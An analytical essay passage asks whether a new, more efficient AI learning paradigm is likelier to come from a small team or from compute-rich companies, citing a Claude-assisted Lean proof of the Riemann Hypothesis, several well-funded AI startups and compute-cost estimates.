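We don't yet know whether the Riemann proof is simple in hindsight. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days later a team at Anthropic, also working with Claude, rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, which is still long. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages and leaves thirteen steps unproved. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler, probably soon.

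If a better learning algorithm, like this proof, combines a few new ideas with a great deal of existing knowledge, an AI that has read everything has an advantage over a person who hasn't. Wide reading may help less if the algorithm comes from a single odd idea that most experts ignore.

In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes was more specific about what he thinks language models can't do. He accepted that one might come up with a new mathematical concept if it had all the ingredients. But its parameters don't change while it works, so he doubted that it could absorb the concept, work with it for months and build further concepts on top. He imagined millions of language models shut in a box for thousands of years with no new data. He thought they would never do anything like what humanity did when it invented mathematics and science with nobody to teach it.

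The Riemann proof makes the practical side of this claim harder to defend. Claude built new ideas on other new ideas over several weeks, and a model can write down what it can't keep in its working memory. But Claude had an expert guiding it and could check its steps in Lean, and nobody has tried the sealed-box test. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, two weeks after the announcement, Byrnes (2026) repeated his view that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

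Researchers can test a new learning algorithm by training a model with it and measuring the errors on new data, though they can't prove it correct in Lean. If Byrnes is right about compute, each test needs little of it. This creates a tension in his argument, because the less compute a test needs, the easier it is for AI systems to run many of them, and the companies with the most chips can run the most. A large company might find the new paradigm this way before any small team does.

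Byrnes could answer that a score can't guide research if every half-built version does worse than a language model. Somebody has to judge which unpromising idea deserves another year, and METR has found that models are still weak at tasks that depend on judgment. Torres notes that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The hardest problem seems to have needed the most human direction. That may change, given how far AI has come since AlphaEvolve's small improvements, and Byrnes's own forecast, which extends to 25 years, leaves time for it.

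He has also said that he isn't sure he cares who finds the new paradigm, because the world would face the same dangerous AI either way. But it matters for the small team. Alpöge needed few human colleagues, but he worked for one of the richest AI companies and had its models to help him. The transformer's inventors were in a similar position at Google. With AI, a discovery may take fewer people but more computing.

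### Companies betting on a new paradigm

Several well-known researchers have left large companies or universities to look for something better than today's language models. They disagree about what is wrong with those models.

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, rejects the idea that scaling up current methods is enough. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever predicted an "age of research". He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that testing a new idea doesn't require the world's largest computer. AlexNet's inventors, for example, used two graphics chips. He expected an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. His company had raised about $3 billion by the time of the interview, but it has published no results that would let outsiders judge its approach.

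Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in 2026. He doesn't think predicting the next word or pixel will lead to human-level AI. His models predict a simplified description of what will happen next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. The best demonstration so far comes from his time at Meta. In 2025 a team there trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory. That is impressively little robot data, but a million hours of video is over a century, so the model isn't yet learning from as little data as a child does.

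David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, rejects human data as the main source of knowledge, following the programme he set out with Sutton. His evidence, like Sutton's, is AlphaZero, which he helped build at Google DeepMind. The company has raised about $1 billion but has yet to show that the method works outside games. Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, so if Silver is right, large computers will probably remain an advantage.

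Flapping Airplanes is the closest to the small team that early AI-risk writers imagined. It has a couple of dozen people and raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with far less data, rejecting the assumption that a useful model must train on most of the internet. The company only became publicly known in January 2026, and it has yet to show a gain large enough to threaten the leading developers. Even if it succeeds, its method could use less data but more computation, which would most benefit the owners of the biggest computing clusters.

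A company that spent $1 billion entirely on computing could buy 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the reader's price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about three times the estimated training run for Grok 4, or enough to train 75,000 AIs if each needed as much computing as Byrnes guesses. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would buy three times as much. These companies have small staffs, but they have far more money than a team in a basement would. They still have much less money than OpenAI, which planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone.

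The funding is weak evidence that any of these companies will succeed. An investor who expects a success to return a hundred times the investment can sensibly back a company that will probably fail. The companies also can't all be right. LeCun has compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, a small part of what intelligence requires, while Silver is betting that it is the largest part.

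### What would count as evidence?

These observations would favour Byrnes and the small team:

- A new method matches a good language model with a hundredth of the data and a hundredth of the computation, and outsiders reproduce the result on a few chips.
- The advantage is already large in small models and doesn't depend on a large budget.
- Language models keep getting better at work that a program can check, but stop improving at open-ended work despite much more computation.
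- A system from an obscure branch of AI goes from toy problems to useful research within months, before the large companies adopt its method.

Others would favour the companies with the most computing power:

- A language model founds and runs a large business without human help, passing Byrnes's own test for AGI.
- Language models learn on the job for months and build on what they discover, without people choosing what they learn.
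- The new method first becomes useful on a huge cluster, and cheaper versions take years to follow.
- AI systems inside a large company find the better algorithm themselves.

A large gain in data efficiency would not necessarily favor small teams. Frontier developers are running short of human text, so a method that let models learn more from each page would help them continue to scale. A small team would need a method that also reduces computation, and enough time to use it before everyone else does.
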